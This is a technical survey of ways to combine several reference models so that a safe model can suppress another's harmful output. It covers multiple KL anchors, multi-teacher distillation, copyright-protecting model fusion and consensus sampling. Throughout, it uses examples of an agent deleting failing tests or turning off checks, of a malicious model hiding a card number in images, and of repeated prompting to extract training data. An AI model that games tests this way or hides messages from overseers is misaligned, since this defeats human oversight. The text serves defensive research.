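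The paper also bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one on the penalized objective. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, but it starts out very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 1, the true reward function is one of 1,000 candidates, and the references cover the possible answers as well as they can. The 95% confidence bound then falls below 1 only after about 69,000 comparisons. The bound grows if policies near the mixture can give some answers much more probability than the mixture does, which becomes easier when a reference has nearly vetoed those answers. The result concerns lost reward, not harm. Wu and Echarghaoui note that the paper's experiments use only two references.

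### Moving anchors and several teachers

Some recent methods apply two penalties to the same answers, but one of the reference policies changes during training. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He et al. keep the model close to its initial version to prevent reward hacking and close to its current version to keep each update small. They report better alignment and more stable training than with standard methods.

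The second anchor, which moves during training, doesn't permanently rule out any additional actions, at least in the standard form of the objective. If training solves each update exactly and repeats until the model stops changing, the final policy is ρ₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β₀), rescaled to sum to 1, where ρ₀ is the initial policy and β₀ is the strength of the penalty toward it. The strength of the other penalty doesn't affect this result because the model and its moving anchor are identical by then. As in *BOND*, the moving anchor limits only how fast the model changes, though that may matter a great deal if training stops early. The final policy excludes only the actions to which the initial policy gives zero probability.

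In 2026, much of the work on learning from several models used on-policy distillation. The student, the model in training, generates an answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities at each token. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. This avoids one weakness of fixed comparisons, because the teacher scores the student's own answers. If several teachers scored every answer and training reduced the student's average divergence from them, counting each token's effect on later ones, the target would be the geometric mixture of the teachers.

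Most of these methods don't do this. They send each prompt to a single teacher:

- *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) trains a student with 9 billion parameters from three teachers that all started as the same model, and chooses the teacher according to the subject of the prompt.
- *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) makes its teachers by adding a different learned prompt to the same model for each task, and likewise gives each example to the teacher for its task.
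- *Latent-MOPD* (2026) also uses one teacher per example, and trains the student to match some of that teacher's internal states as well as its output.

Under this arrangement, a teacher cannot veto anything on another teacher's prompts. If the coding teacher deletes inconvenient tests, a more careful mathematics teacher can influence that behavior only through what the student generalizes from it. *Latent-MOPD* contrasts these methods with older ones that average several teachers' predictions on the same text. Averaging combines the teachers, but an arithmetic average still gives some probability to any action that one of them supports.

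Even a single teacher's veto can be weaker than under the full reverse KL divergence. To save computation, *M3OPD-Reasoner* compares the student and teacher only on the tokens to which the teacher gives the highest probability at each position. If the student puts all its probability on a token outside that set, the loss at that position is at most 1 nat, however low the teacher's probability for that token. The full divergence would be 13.8 nats if the teacher gave the token a probability of one in a million, and infinite if it gave the token zero probability. Comparing only the top tokens may work well for teaching a student to reason, but it removes the steep penalty that a veto depends on.

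*Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) comes closer to a combination that lets each teacher influence the result. It treats what each teacher learned as a difference to pass on to the student, and normalizes the combined result with one softmax. If these differences add up in full, a teacher that has learned to lower a token's log-probability by 5 nats lowers it by 5 nats in the combined target, whereas the geometric mean of two teachers would halve the effect. But another teacher that has learned to raise the same token by 5 nats cancels the reduction. The paper cites several 2026 studies in which teachers counteracted each other or a later teacher overwrote what an earlier one had taught. People who want one model with many skills see such conflicts as a fault to remove, but a designer who wants a veto needs some of them to survive training.

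## Copyright protection by agreement between two models

Copyright researchers have tested whether one model can suppress another's harmful behavior, a question the training studies left out. Copying suits this test because it is easy to detect and count. Language and image models memorize some of their training data and sometimes reproduce it, which can infringe copyright. In 2023 Vyas and colleagues proposed a safeguard that combines two models, each of which may have memorized works that the other was not trained on.

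### Near access-freeness

Under US law, someone who claims infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's rights. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model p, for each protected work C, with a model s trained without C. They call p k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, p diverges from the corresponding s by at most k bits.

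The usual measure here is the max-KL divergence, the largest value of log₂( p(y)/s(y) ) over all outputs y. If it is at most k, then p(y) ≤ 2ᵏ · s(y) for every output, which is the quantilizer's cap with 2ᵏ in place of 1/q. So for any set of outputs E,

p(E) ≤ 2ᵏ · s(E)

If E contains every output substantially similar to C, the model can copy C at most 2ᵏ times as often as a model trained without C.

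A model that wasn't trained on a protected passage is usually very unlikely to reproduce it. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, measured how likely a model trained only on openly licensed text was to write each of 758 protected 64-token passages. The median passage had a log-probability of −205 nats, or about one chance in 10⁸⁹. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also tested four books published after the models were trained, and could extract only boilerplate and quotations from older sources.

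A prompt can raise the baseline. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, even a model that never trained on the poem will repeat it. Vyas and colleagues accept this because a tool isn't to blame for text its user pastes into it.

### Two models, each safe for the other's works

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two parts, so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each. The model that never saw a given work is the safe one for that work. They then sample from the normalized minimum of the two models,

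p(y) = min( q₁(y), q₂(y) ) / Z

where Z is the overlap, or 1 − TV(q₁, q₂), with TV standing for the total variation distance. The minimum is never larger than either model's probability, so for any set of outputs E,

p(E) ≤ qᵢ(E) / ( 1 − TV(q₁, q₂) ), for i = 1 and i = 2

The probability of copying a work is therefore at most the probability that the model that never saw the work would produce it, divided by the overlap. Very little overlap is enough for a strong guarantee. If the models overlapped by only one part in a billion, the bound for the median passage above would still be about one in 10⁸⁰.

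Neither model could be a single safe reference, because each has memorized works from its own half of the data. For a work in the first half the safe model is q₂, and for a work in the second half it is q₁. The combined model satisfies both bounds, so the user does not need to know which model is safe for which work. A larger β toward one model could not achieve this, as in the example of the failing test. A model trained on no protected works could be a safe reference, but it would also lack the facts and skills those works contain. The combined model can keep knowledge that both halves of the data support, while giving a very low probability to wording that only one model memorized.

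The guarantee fails if both models were trained on the work, because both may then give a high probability to copying it. If each work can appear in up to m items of training data, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into m + 1 parts and train one model on each, so that at least one model is trained without the work. Finding every quotation, excerpt and adaptation of a work is much harder than removing exact duplicates, and each extra part leaves every model with less data.

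### The weaker version for the geometric mean

Vyas and colleagues also analyze the equally weighted geometric mixture. Its KL divergences from the two models add up to −2 · log₂ G, where G is the normalizer, so neither can exceed that figure. But KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can be low even if a model occasionally produces a very harmful output. Suppose a model copies a passage 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like a safe model that would write the passage with a log-probability of −205 nats. Its KL divergence from the safe model is only about 2 nats.

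A bound on KL divergence limits events only under an extra condition. The log-ratio ln( p(y)/s(y) ) has to stay close to its average for nearly all outputs that p produces. If it is within a fraction ε of the average except with probability δ, then

p(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · s(E) + δ

The model that copies 1% of the time fails this condition, because its log-ratio is about 200 nats when it copies and about zero otherwise.

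The Hölder bound derived earlier guarantees, without this condition, that the geometric mixture copies with a probability of at most the square root of the safe model's probability of doing so, divided by G. For the median passage, that is about one in 10⁴⁴ before dividing by G, compared with one in 10⁸⁹ for the minimum before dividing by the overlap. Both are negligible, but only if the mixture applies to whole outputs.

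### When each model copies half the time

Vyas and colleagues illustrate the construction with two models. Each outputs its own memorized work half the time and otherwise draws from a shared distribution that contains neither work.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Arithmetic mean | Minimum or geometric mean, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Work 2 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
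| Anything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The average of the models still copies half the time, while the minimum and the geometric mean never copy. Normalizing doubles the probability of everything else, which is harmless here because everything else is original. The total variation distance is ½, so the bound allows any output at most twice the probability that either model gives it. Outputs from the common distribution reach that limit, so the bound of 1 bit is exact. (The paper describes this bound as loose by a factor of two, but that is true only of the KL bound, which is 2 bits when the actual divergence is 1.)

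### Rejection sampling and the first experiments

Vyas and colleagues avoid computing the normalizer by using the accept-or-redraw method described earlier. The simplest version draws from any model p, even one trained on all the data, until it gets an output y for which log₂( p(y)/qᵢ(y) ) is at most k for both safe models. If it accepts a fraction ν of outputs, the final model is near access-free at k + log₂(1/ν) bits. This is k + 1 bits when k is set so that half the outputs pass.

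They tested this on a small image generator. The training data included many copies of two extra images, which together made up about 2% of the total. All copies of one image went into one half of the data, and all copies of the other went into the other half. A model trained on all the data reproduced both images. With k set to 500 bits, the filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy. They estimate that a typical image of this kind carries about 7,680 bits, so even a 500-bit limit would put the chance of an exact copy below one in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰, though near copies would be more likely.

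The language experiment combined two small models at every token. For models with 350 million parameters, the minimum reduced the prediction loss from 3.20 to 3.16, and the geometric mean reduced it to 3.13. The average divergence per token under the minimum was 7% of the entropy, which suggests that the guarantee could remain strong over long passages. But the experiment did not measure copying, and combining the models one token at a time turned out to be a serious weakness.

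### Prompts that defeat the guarantee

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still let users copy its training data word for word. Copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas, but anyone may use the ideas themselves. A user might describe a children's book by its themes, without quoting it, and receive the whole text.

In the proof, each model has a lookup table. If the prompt matches the ideas of a work in that model's training data, the model returns the work, and otherwise it behaves normally. Suppose model 1 has the book and returns it with certainty, while model 2 was not trained on it and would write it with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Because model 1 gives every other output zero probability, the minimum of the two models' probabilities is 10⁻³⁰ for the book and zero for everything else. Normalizing then raises the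 book's probability to 1.

The theorem still holds, but with an overlap of 10⁻³⁰ the bound is also 1. This is the same failure as when two references share only a mistake. The half-copying models avoid it because they share many harmless outputs. If the combined model abstained instead of normalizing, it would return the book with probability only 10⁻³⁰. The rejection-sampling version is similar in that, as Cohen notes, it may never finish on such prompts.

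A fixed k for every prompt rules out this failure, but a user can still extract training data through repeated prompts. For example, if a safe model only flips coins and a second model returns the next k bits of its training data, each answer is within k bits of the safe model, but a user who works through the data in order recovers all of it. A smaller k only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time, so a user who asks roughly 1,000 times and takes the majority answer can identify the bit with about 99% confidence. Repetition weakens a quantilizer's guarantee in much the same way.

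Abstention doesn't stop the leak either. Suppose a user asks for one bit of the data, and model 1 always gives the correct bit while model 2 gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The unnormalized minimum returns the correct bit half the time and abstains the other half. It never returns the wrong bit, so the user can learn the correct one by asking until it answers.

These are constructed models, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings, but there is some experimental evidence of the problem. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on a protected image generator. Repeated prompting with an image's original caption raised the chance of a copy from 0.4% to 13.6%, and repeated prompting with specially optimized prompts raised it from 8.5% to 77.4%. The researchers used a version of the filter that fixed the acceptance rate instead of k, so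 the original theorem does not directly apply.

The legal argument also has a gap. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would have produced it anyway, and Cohen agrees. The combined model had access to the work, so any legal protection has to come from making similar outputs rare.

### Clean-room protection

Cohen replaces near access-freeness with a definition that covers a user's whole interaction with a model. The definition takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. For each protected work, it compares the same user's chance of copying with the real model and with a model trained on data that excludes the work and everything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user whose chance of copying would be at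 most β with the tested work excluded has a chance of at most κ with the real model. This protects users who ask many questions or describe a work's ideas, but not those who set out to copy.

Differential privacy meets this definition under one condition on the data. It is a property of training methods that limits how much adding or removing one item can change the probability of any resulting model, usually to a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ. Because the limit applies to the trained model, it covers anything a user does with that model, including repeated prompts. The condition is that each protected work influences at most one item in the training data. If the data draw on N protected works, then

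κ = ( e^ε · N + 1 ) · β + N · δ

The factor N makes the result weak for large datasets. With ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk of copying below 10% requires the user's clean-room risk to be at most about 3 in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a risk between one in a million and one in a billion, and considers the approach most practical for datasets of tens of thousands of items, as in fine-tuning. Training a large model from scratch on data that meet the condition would be hopeless.

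This approach limits what a model can learn from any one work during training, and it does not use agreement between models. The two-model method instead lets each model memorize freely and is meant to suppress the memorized material afterwards.

### Later ways of fusing models

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) also combines models, this time for language, and shows that taking the geometric mean of their probabilities at every token still copies long passages. Suppose model 1 has memorized a passage and gives each next word a probability of 99.9%, while model 2 gives it 10%. If both divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, the normalized geometric mean gives the memorized word a probability of 91%. The combined model then writes 50 memorized words in a row about 1% of the time, although model 2 alone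 would do so once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. This happens because the rule does not account for how improbable the text so far already is under model 2.

Their method, CP-Fuse, tracks this. At each token, it weights a geometric mean of the two models' probabilities to keep the text's log-probability as balanced as possible between them. If one model has dominated the text so far, the next token either restores the balance on average or comes from the other model alone. In the example, once three memorized words have appeared, CP-Fuse draws the next word from model 2, which continues the passage only 10% of the time.

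Abad and colleagues tested this method on models with 7 billion parameters. They overtrained two models until each memorized its own 3,000 examples, then prompted each with the beginnings of those examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact matches with the first model's data, for the worst 5% of outputs.

| Method | Python code | Math abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
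| Model trained on this data | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Geometric mean at each token | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model that never saw this data | 43 | 42 | 26 |

CP-Fuse's rate of copying was close to that of the model that never saw the data. This is direct evidence that agreement can suppress a behavior that one model shows almost every time. The protection did not reduce accuracy: on a set of programming problems, CP-Fuse solved 47%, compared with 43% and 42% for the two models alone. However, the test used data split cleanly between the models, and balancing the models does not set a fixed limit on the probability of copying.

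Newer methods don't require two models trained on separate data. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) introduces TokenSwap, which replaces some of a large model's token probabilities with those of a model too small to memorize much. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a "risky" model trained on mixed data with a safe one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method uses the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within a KL budget around the safe model's. This distribution is again a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, and the budgets for all tokens add up to a limit on the whole text. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, so the method carries the rest over to later tokens.

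He and colleagues compared methods using a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a risky one of 70 billion, at settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying. In biographies, 53% of the claims produced by their method, anchored decoding, were correct, compared with 44% for TokenSwap, 20% for CP-Fuse and 9% for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it assumes two equally capable models with separate protected data. Anchored decoding gives up the distinctive feature of the two-model construction, which is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance which model is safe, and its guarantee comes from a single reference.

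That guarantee can also be empty. Vijayavallabh proves that a budget of K nats guarantees no protection for a work whose log-probability under the safe model is −K or higher. At the recommended setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats, while 205 nats is enough to remove the guarantee for the median protected passage. The budget exceeded this threshold for all 758 passages. At 0.5 nats per token, the guarantee still allowed up to a 63% chance of copying a typical 50-token passage, and a language-model judge found the resulting text no better than the safe model's own. Actual copying began only at budgets where the guarantee was already empty, so the method may protect more in practice than its proof guarantees.

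Vijayavallabh instead proposes best-of-N sampling from the safe model, with any rule for choosing among the answers. The method's cap does not loosen as texts get longer. Even when the memorizing model was used to choose among the answers, the method reproduced none of 100 protected passages nearly word for word. But it cannot supply knowledge that the safe model lacks. On trivia questions it scored 19%, compared with 62% for anchored decoding with a budget so large that it simply used the risky model.

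## Consensus sampling when the safe models are unknown

Anchored decoding and best-of-N sampling from a safe model both require the designer to know which model is safe. The designer can't always learn this from the models' outputs. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or leave a weakness in a program that passes review, and cryptographers have proved that some such harms are undetectable from the output alone, however capable the inspector. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing the probabilities that different models assign to an output instead. Its algorithm takes k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and returns an answer only if enough of the models were reasonably likely to write it. The algorithm extends the two-model copyright method, which roughly corresponds to s = 1.

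Suppose two models answer a question independently and produce the same text. Even if one is malicious, the other still wrote the same text. Long answers almost never match exactly, so the algorithm compares probabilities instead. If one model writes a text and another gives that text about the same probability, returning the text adds little risk.

This rules out any answer that only one model could have written, even if it is the best. Kalai and colleagues consider the loss unavoidable, because a model that seems uniquely brilliant could be the malicious one. They cite a random-number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency, years after the US standards agency NIST had adopted it.

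### The algorithm

The designer chooses s and a maximum number of draws, R. For each prompt, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these values divided by the mean of all k.
4. Otherwise draw again. After R failed draws, abstain.

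The ratio in step 3 is never above 1, because the smallest values can't have a higher mean than the whole set. It equals 1 if all the models give y the same probability, and 0 if at least s of them give it zero probability.

Take the software agent with the failing test again, and suppose it has three references. Reference 2 and a new reference 3 rarely delete the test, while the bad reference deletes it 99% of the time. With s = 2, the calculation for each action is:

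| Action | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Bad reference | Mean of two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.005 | 0.2025 | 0.335 | 60% |
| Ask a colleague | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.1520 | 0.235 | 65% |
| Delete the test | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.990 | 0.0015 | 0.331 | 0.5% |
| Turn off the check | 0.199 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.0495 | 0.099 | 50% |

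An agent that picked a reference at random and copied it would delete the test 33% of the time. The equally weighted geometric mixture of the three would do so 5.6% of the time. Consensus sampling with a single draw deletes the test 0.15% of the time but abstains 59% of the time. Allowing up to five draws lowers the abstention rate to 7.4% and raises the deletion rate to 0.34%.

### Proof of the risk bound

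The chance that one draw produces y and the algorithm returns it is the mean of all k probabilities (the chance of drawing y) times the ratio in step 3. The mean of all k cancels, leaving

m(y) = the mean of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to y

A malicious model can make a harmful answer more likely to come up, but the chance of acceptance then falls by the same factor.

There are at most R draws, so the algorithm returns y with a probability q(y) of at most R · m(y). Now let U be any set of outputs, and S any group of s models. For each y, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from the models in S. Summing over U gives

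q(U) ≤ R · Σ m(y) ≤ R · (1/s) · Σ pᵢ(U)

where the first sum runs over the outputs in U and the second over the models in S. This is true for every group of s models, including the s models least likely to produce an output in U. The risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

The proof does not depend on what U contains, so the bound covers every possible harm, and nobody has to define or recognize "unsafe". The safest group can differ from one harm to another. In the example, references 2 and 3 are the safest pair for deleting the test, with an average of 0.15%, so the bound for five draws is 0.75%. For turning off the check, the safest pair is reference 3 and the bad reference.

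The bound has the same form as a quantilizer's with q = 1/R, except that the reference is the average of an unknown group. It is also loose when R is large. If Z is the sum of m(y) over all outputs, the exact probability of returning y is

q(y) = ( 1 − (1−Z)^R ) · m(y) / Z

so the factor multiplying the safe models' risk never exceeds 1/Z, however many draws the designer allows. Here Z is 0.4055 and the factor stays below 2.5, which limits deletion to 0.37%. Kalai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best available: for the same models, no other rule can abstain less often without a larger worst-case factor.

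A bound that is a multiple of the safe models' risk is only reassuring if that risk is tiny. Kalai (2025), in a talk on the method, described it as effective when unsafe outputs are "very, very unlikely" under an aligned model. In a simulation in the paper, two safe sources produced 64-bit strings almost at random, while a third fixed some of the bits to spell out a secret. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets far better than short ones, since a random string contains a given one-bit secret half the time. If the two safe sources were identical, the formula implies that two-thirds of the returned strings would contain a one-bit secret, the same share as with a plain mixture. Only about 0.003% would contain a 16-bit secret.

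### Abstention and the choice of s

Each draw succeeds with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains with probability exactly (1−Z)^R. If the models have no outputs in common, Z is zero and the algorithm always abstains.

Kalai and colleagues also bound Z from below, whatever the unsafe models do, provided that a majority of the models are safe. Of the k models, only k − s can give y more than the s-th smallest probability. So among any k − s + 1 models, at least one gives y no more than that. When s is more than half of k, the designer can take all k − s + 1 from the safe group. The s-th smallest probability is then at least the minimum over these safe models. Summing over all outputs gives

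Z ≥ (overlap of those k − s + 1 safe models) / s

If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This limit falls below 10% at 22 draws and below 1% at 44, but with 44 draws the simple risk bound is 44 times the safe models' average risk. In the software example, references 2 and 3 overlap by 0.799, so the probability of abstaining with five draws is at most 7.8%, close to the actual 7.4%.

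Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but unsafe models can force the algorithm to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the safe models would write. The software example shows how much depends on s. All three rows allow up to five draws.

| Assumed number of safe models | Abstains | Deletes the test | Deletes the test, as a share of actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 95% | 0.49% | 9.1% |
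| s = 2 | 7.4% | 0.34% | 0.37% |
| s = 3 | 0% | 33% | 33% |

With s = 3, every draw passes and the algorithm is a plain mixture. With s = 1, the designer assumes the least, but the agent is almost useless, and when it does act, it deletes the test far more often than with s = 2. This is because the bad reference gives every sensible action a very low probability, which is enough to block those actions at s = 1. The overall deletion rate of 0.49% is still within the bound of 0.5% (five times reference 2's 0.1%), but mainly because the agent rarely acts.

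### A test with hidden messages in images

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on the harm that motivated it. Three sources generated pictures from 30 short prompts using Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. Two were ordinary runs of the model. The third used a published technique to hide a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture. Its pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of them.

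The next table gives the results for s = 2, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. This report adds the last column, which is calculated from the abstention formula.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a hidden message | Predicted abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% (0–12) | 33% (17–53) | 0% |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 37% (20–56) | 0% (0–12) | 50% |
| Consensus, R = 2 | 23% (10–42) | 0% (0–12) | 25% |
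| Consensus, R = 3 | 10% (2–27) | 0% (0–12) | 13% |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0% (0–12) | 0% (0–12) | 6% |

The plain mixture's rate is 33% by design, because one of the three sources hides messages. The predictions follow from the set-up. The two ordinary sources are the same model, so their overlap is 1, and the third source puts all its probability on a single picture, so Z is almost exactly 0.5. The measured rates are consistent with the predictions, though getting no abstentions at R = 4 was slightly lucky.

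Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, not a benchmark against optimized attacks. With 30 prompts, the data alone can't rule out a failure rate of 12%, though the theorem implies a far lower one. The test also doesn't show whether separately trained models would agree often enough to be useful, since the safe sources were identical.

### How overlap shrinks with length

Small disagreements multiply over a long answer. Suppose two safe models differ only slightly, so that the normalizer of their geometric mixture, G, is 0.98 for each token, and that the tokens are independent. For the whole answer, G is 0.98 raised to the number of tokens, and the overlap is even smaller than G. G falls to 0.90 after 5 tokens, 0.36 after 50 and 0.00004 after 500.

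If a third model shares nothing with these two, then for 500 tokens Z is at most 0.00002. The algorithm would need at least 34,000 draws to answer half the time, and each draw requires generating a complete answer and scoring it with all three models. The guarantee may still hold. A safe model produces a given 67-bit message (about the length of the card number) by chance roughly once in 10²⁰ attempts, and multiplying that probability by 34,000 leaves it negligible. But for a harm that safe models cause once in 100,000 answers, the simple bound would rise to 34%. To keep an overlap of 0.2 over 500 tokens, the two models would need a G of at least 0.997 per token.

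Real tokens aren't independent, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this could increase overlap. Two models may prefer different punctuation styles, but a good model continues in whatever style the text already uses, so the disagreement may reduce overlap only once instead of at every comma. They still consider low overlap the method's central limitation, and note that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. They expect more overlap for short, constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

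Experiments in *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) support this. All the models were copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned to label what a user's request is about. Some copies were also trained on harmful medical advice and others on sound advice. Consensus sampling then combined four copies at a time, with s = 1 and up to 20 draws. It answered 321 to 326 of 360 labeling requests, which call for a short answer in a fixed format, but only one or two of 80 open-ended medical questions. The number of labeling requests answered depended on how many of the four copies had learned harmful advice.

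With s raised to 3, the method answered 78 of the 80 medical questions in the group with three soundly trained copies, and only one answer was harmful. But the designer has to be right about s. In the group with three harmful copies, the safest three models averaged 36% harmful answers, so at s = 3 the theorem would give no guarantee after the third draw.

Even a small disagreement can block an answer. In another of their tests, two models had both learned to end every reply with a joke, but each had also learned to begin with its own odd prefix. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because each model's answers opened with a word that the other would almost never write.

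When only the final answer matters, different models can agree more often. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same answer to 94% of the problems in a grade-school math set, 85% of those in a competition set and 20% of those from a harder contest, AIME 2025. Consensus sampling could take advantage of this if the models shared only a short final answer and not the reasoning behind it. (Unanimous answers can still be wrong: on two sets of broader expert-level questions, only 77% and 70% of them were correct.)

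### Attempts to answer more often

One response to frequent abstention is to forbid it. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, describe reliable consensus sampling, first posted in December 2025. When all R draws fail, their method goes back to the rejected answers. It keeps up to s of those that had the highest chance of acceptance, and returns the one for which the k − s largest model probabilities add up to the most. The risk bound gains an extra term:

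q(U) ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models) + (1−Z)^R · ρ(U)

where ρ(U) is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues treat the new term as negligible because (1−Z)^R shrinks as R grows. It does so only if Z stays well above zero. For the 500-token answers above, with ten draws, (1−Z)^R is 0.9998, and the bound is hardly better than ρ(U), which could be close to 1.

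In the image test, the source that hides messages gives its own picture a probability of 1, far more than any ordinary picture gets, so the last step picks that picture whenever it is among the remaining candidates. By calculation, reliable consensus sampling would return a hidden message 22% of the time with two draws and 3.7% with four. The original algorithm would almost never return one, because it would abstain instead.

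Their experiments used simulated distributions as the unsafe models and measured a "safe rate", the share of answers that came from a safe model. Averaged over all settings, the new method's safe rate was 77%, compared with 13% for the original. But every abstention counts as a failure, and the original abstained 76% of the time while the new method never did. The safe rate also does not depend on whether an answer is harmful. An answer drawn from an unsafe model counts against the method even if every safe model was equally likely to write it, which is precisely when consensus sampling accepts it.

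Narang and colleagues check agreement at each token instead of over the whole answer. They wanted rules stricter than the averaging that several KL penalties produce. One rule is the normalized minimum of the models' next-token probabilities. Another, the base-relative minimum, compares each model's probability for a token with that of the base model they all started from. If all the models changed the probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest change. Otherwise it keeps the base model's value. A third, the quorum rule, uses the q-th largest probability, so q models are enough to support a token.

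The next table gives the percentage of harmful medical answers for groups of four copies, out of 80 requests.

| Method | One harmful copy, three sound | Three harmful copies, one sound |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 21% | 43% |
| Average of the copies' weights | 6% | 36% |
| Minimum at each token | 10% | 16% |
| Quorum of three | 1% | 45% |
| Base-relative minimum | 4% | 4% |
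| Consensus sampling, s = 1 | 0% (answered 2 of 80) | 0% (answered 1 of 80) |

All the methods except consensus sampling answered every request. The minimum reduced the harm but lost the guarantee, because it renormalizes at every token. In the second group, it gave harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with 4% for the one sound copy. The base-relative rule did as well as that copy without anyone having to identify which copy was sound. But its safety depends partly on one trusted reference, because it falls back on the base model wherever the copies disagree. The base model gave harmful advice once in 80 answers. The quorum rule worked well until the harmful copies could form a quorum by themselves.

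The quorum helps when only some of the models have learned a skill. With four models, three of which had learned to end with a joke, the minimum kept the joke in none of 128 answers and the quorum kept it in 104. Narang and colleagues also tried to recognize agreement between different wordings. Each model writes a few short continuations, and a model's probability for a token rises when another model's continuation with a similar meaning begins with that token. With this step, two models that introduced their jokes with different labels, "Joke" and "Humor", kept the joke in 111 of 128 answers, compared with 5 without it. These labels are easy to match, however, and matching by meaning takes the method further from any proof about probabilities.

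Kalai and colleagues would rather change the models so that they overlap more. They suggest having a small model, probably too weak to hide messages, write the final text. Larger models could give it short hints or check whether its answer is valid. Developers could also train the larger models to write much like the small one. The models would then share a standard way of expressing an answer and differ mainly in what they contribute to it. Kalai and colleagues have not tested any of these ideas. Weighted sampling of the kind that Chan and colleagues use can find rare agreement sooner, but it can't replace these changes because it doesn't make the models agree more.

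They also suggest multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but the risk bound grows by the same factor. They reason that a malicious model probably can't exploit the whole allowance if it doesn't know the other models' probabilities. This is a reasonable guess about attackers, but relying on it gives up part of the guarantee.

### Repeated calls

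The risk bound applies to one answer to one prompt, and the risk adds up over many calls. If the safe models cause some harm once in a billion answers and R is 10, each call carries a risk of at most one in 100 million. Over a million calls, the bound on the total risk is 1%.

Information leaks also accumulate over repeated calls. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves exactly as if the safe models had drawn R answers and the unsafe models could only influence which of these it returns, or whether it abstains. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so one call can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the safe models would reveal. With R = 4, the limit is about 2.3 bits, so a single call could not reliably reveal a 67-bit card number, but after 29 calls the bound no longer rules this out.

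Harm spread over several outputs is even harder to limit. An agent that calls the algorithm at each of n steps can make a particular sequence up to Rⁿ times as likely as it would be if a randomly chosen safe model acted at each step. Quantilizing step by step has the same weakness. Applying the algorithm to whole plans would avoid this multiplication, but the models would overlap much less. Kalai and colleagues leave extending the algorithm to agents and repeated interactions as an open problem.

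## References learned from data and situations they have not seen

The methods so far rely on at least one safe reference. In practice, the reference is usually a model trained to imitate trusted people, and the agent stays close to the imitation in the hope that this keeps it close to the people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that this can fail in new situations even if the imitator is ideal. (The first author is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who proposed clean-room protection.)

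### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Suppose a trusted person always asks before deleting a file. An imitation of that person asks 99% of the time and deletes without asking 1% of the time, and an agent copies the imitation exactly. The divergence KL(person ‖ imitation) is only 0.01 nats, and KL(agent ‖ imitation) is zero. But KL(agent ‖ person) is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes without asking, which the person never does.

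This happens because training an imitator reduces forward KL, whereas the agent's penalty is reverse KL. The penalty for deleting would be infinite if the reference were the person, but it is finite when the reference is the imitation.

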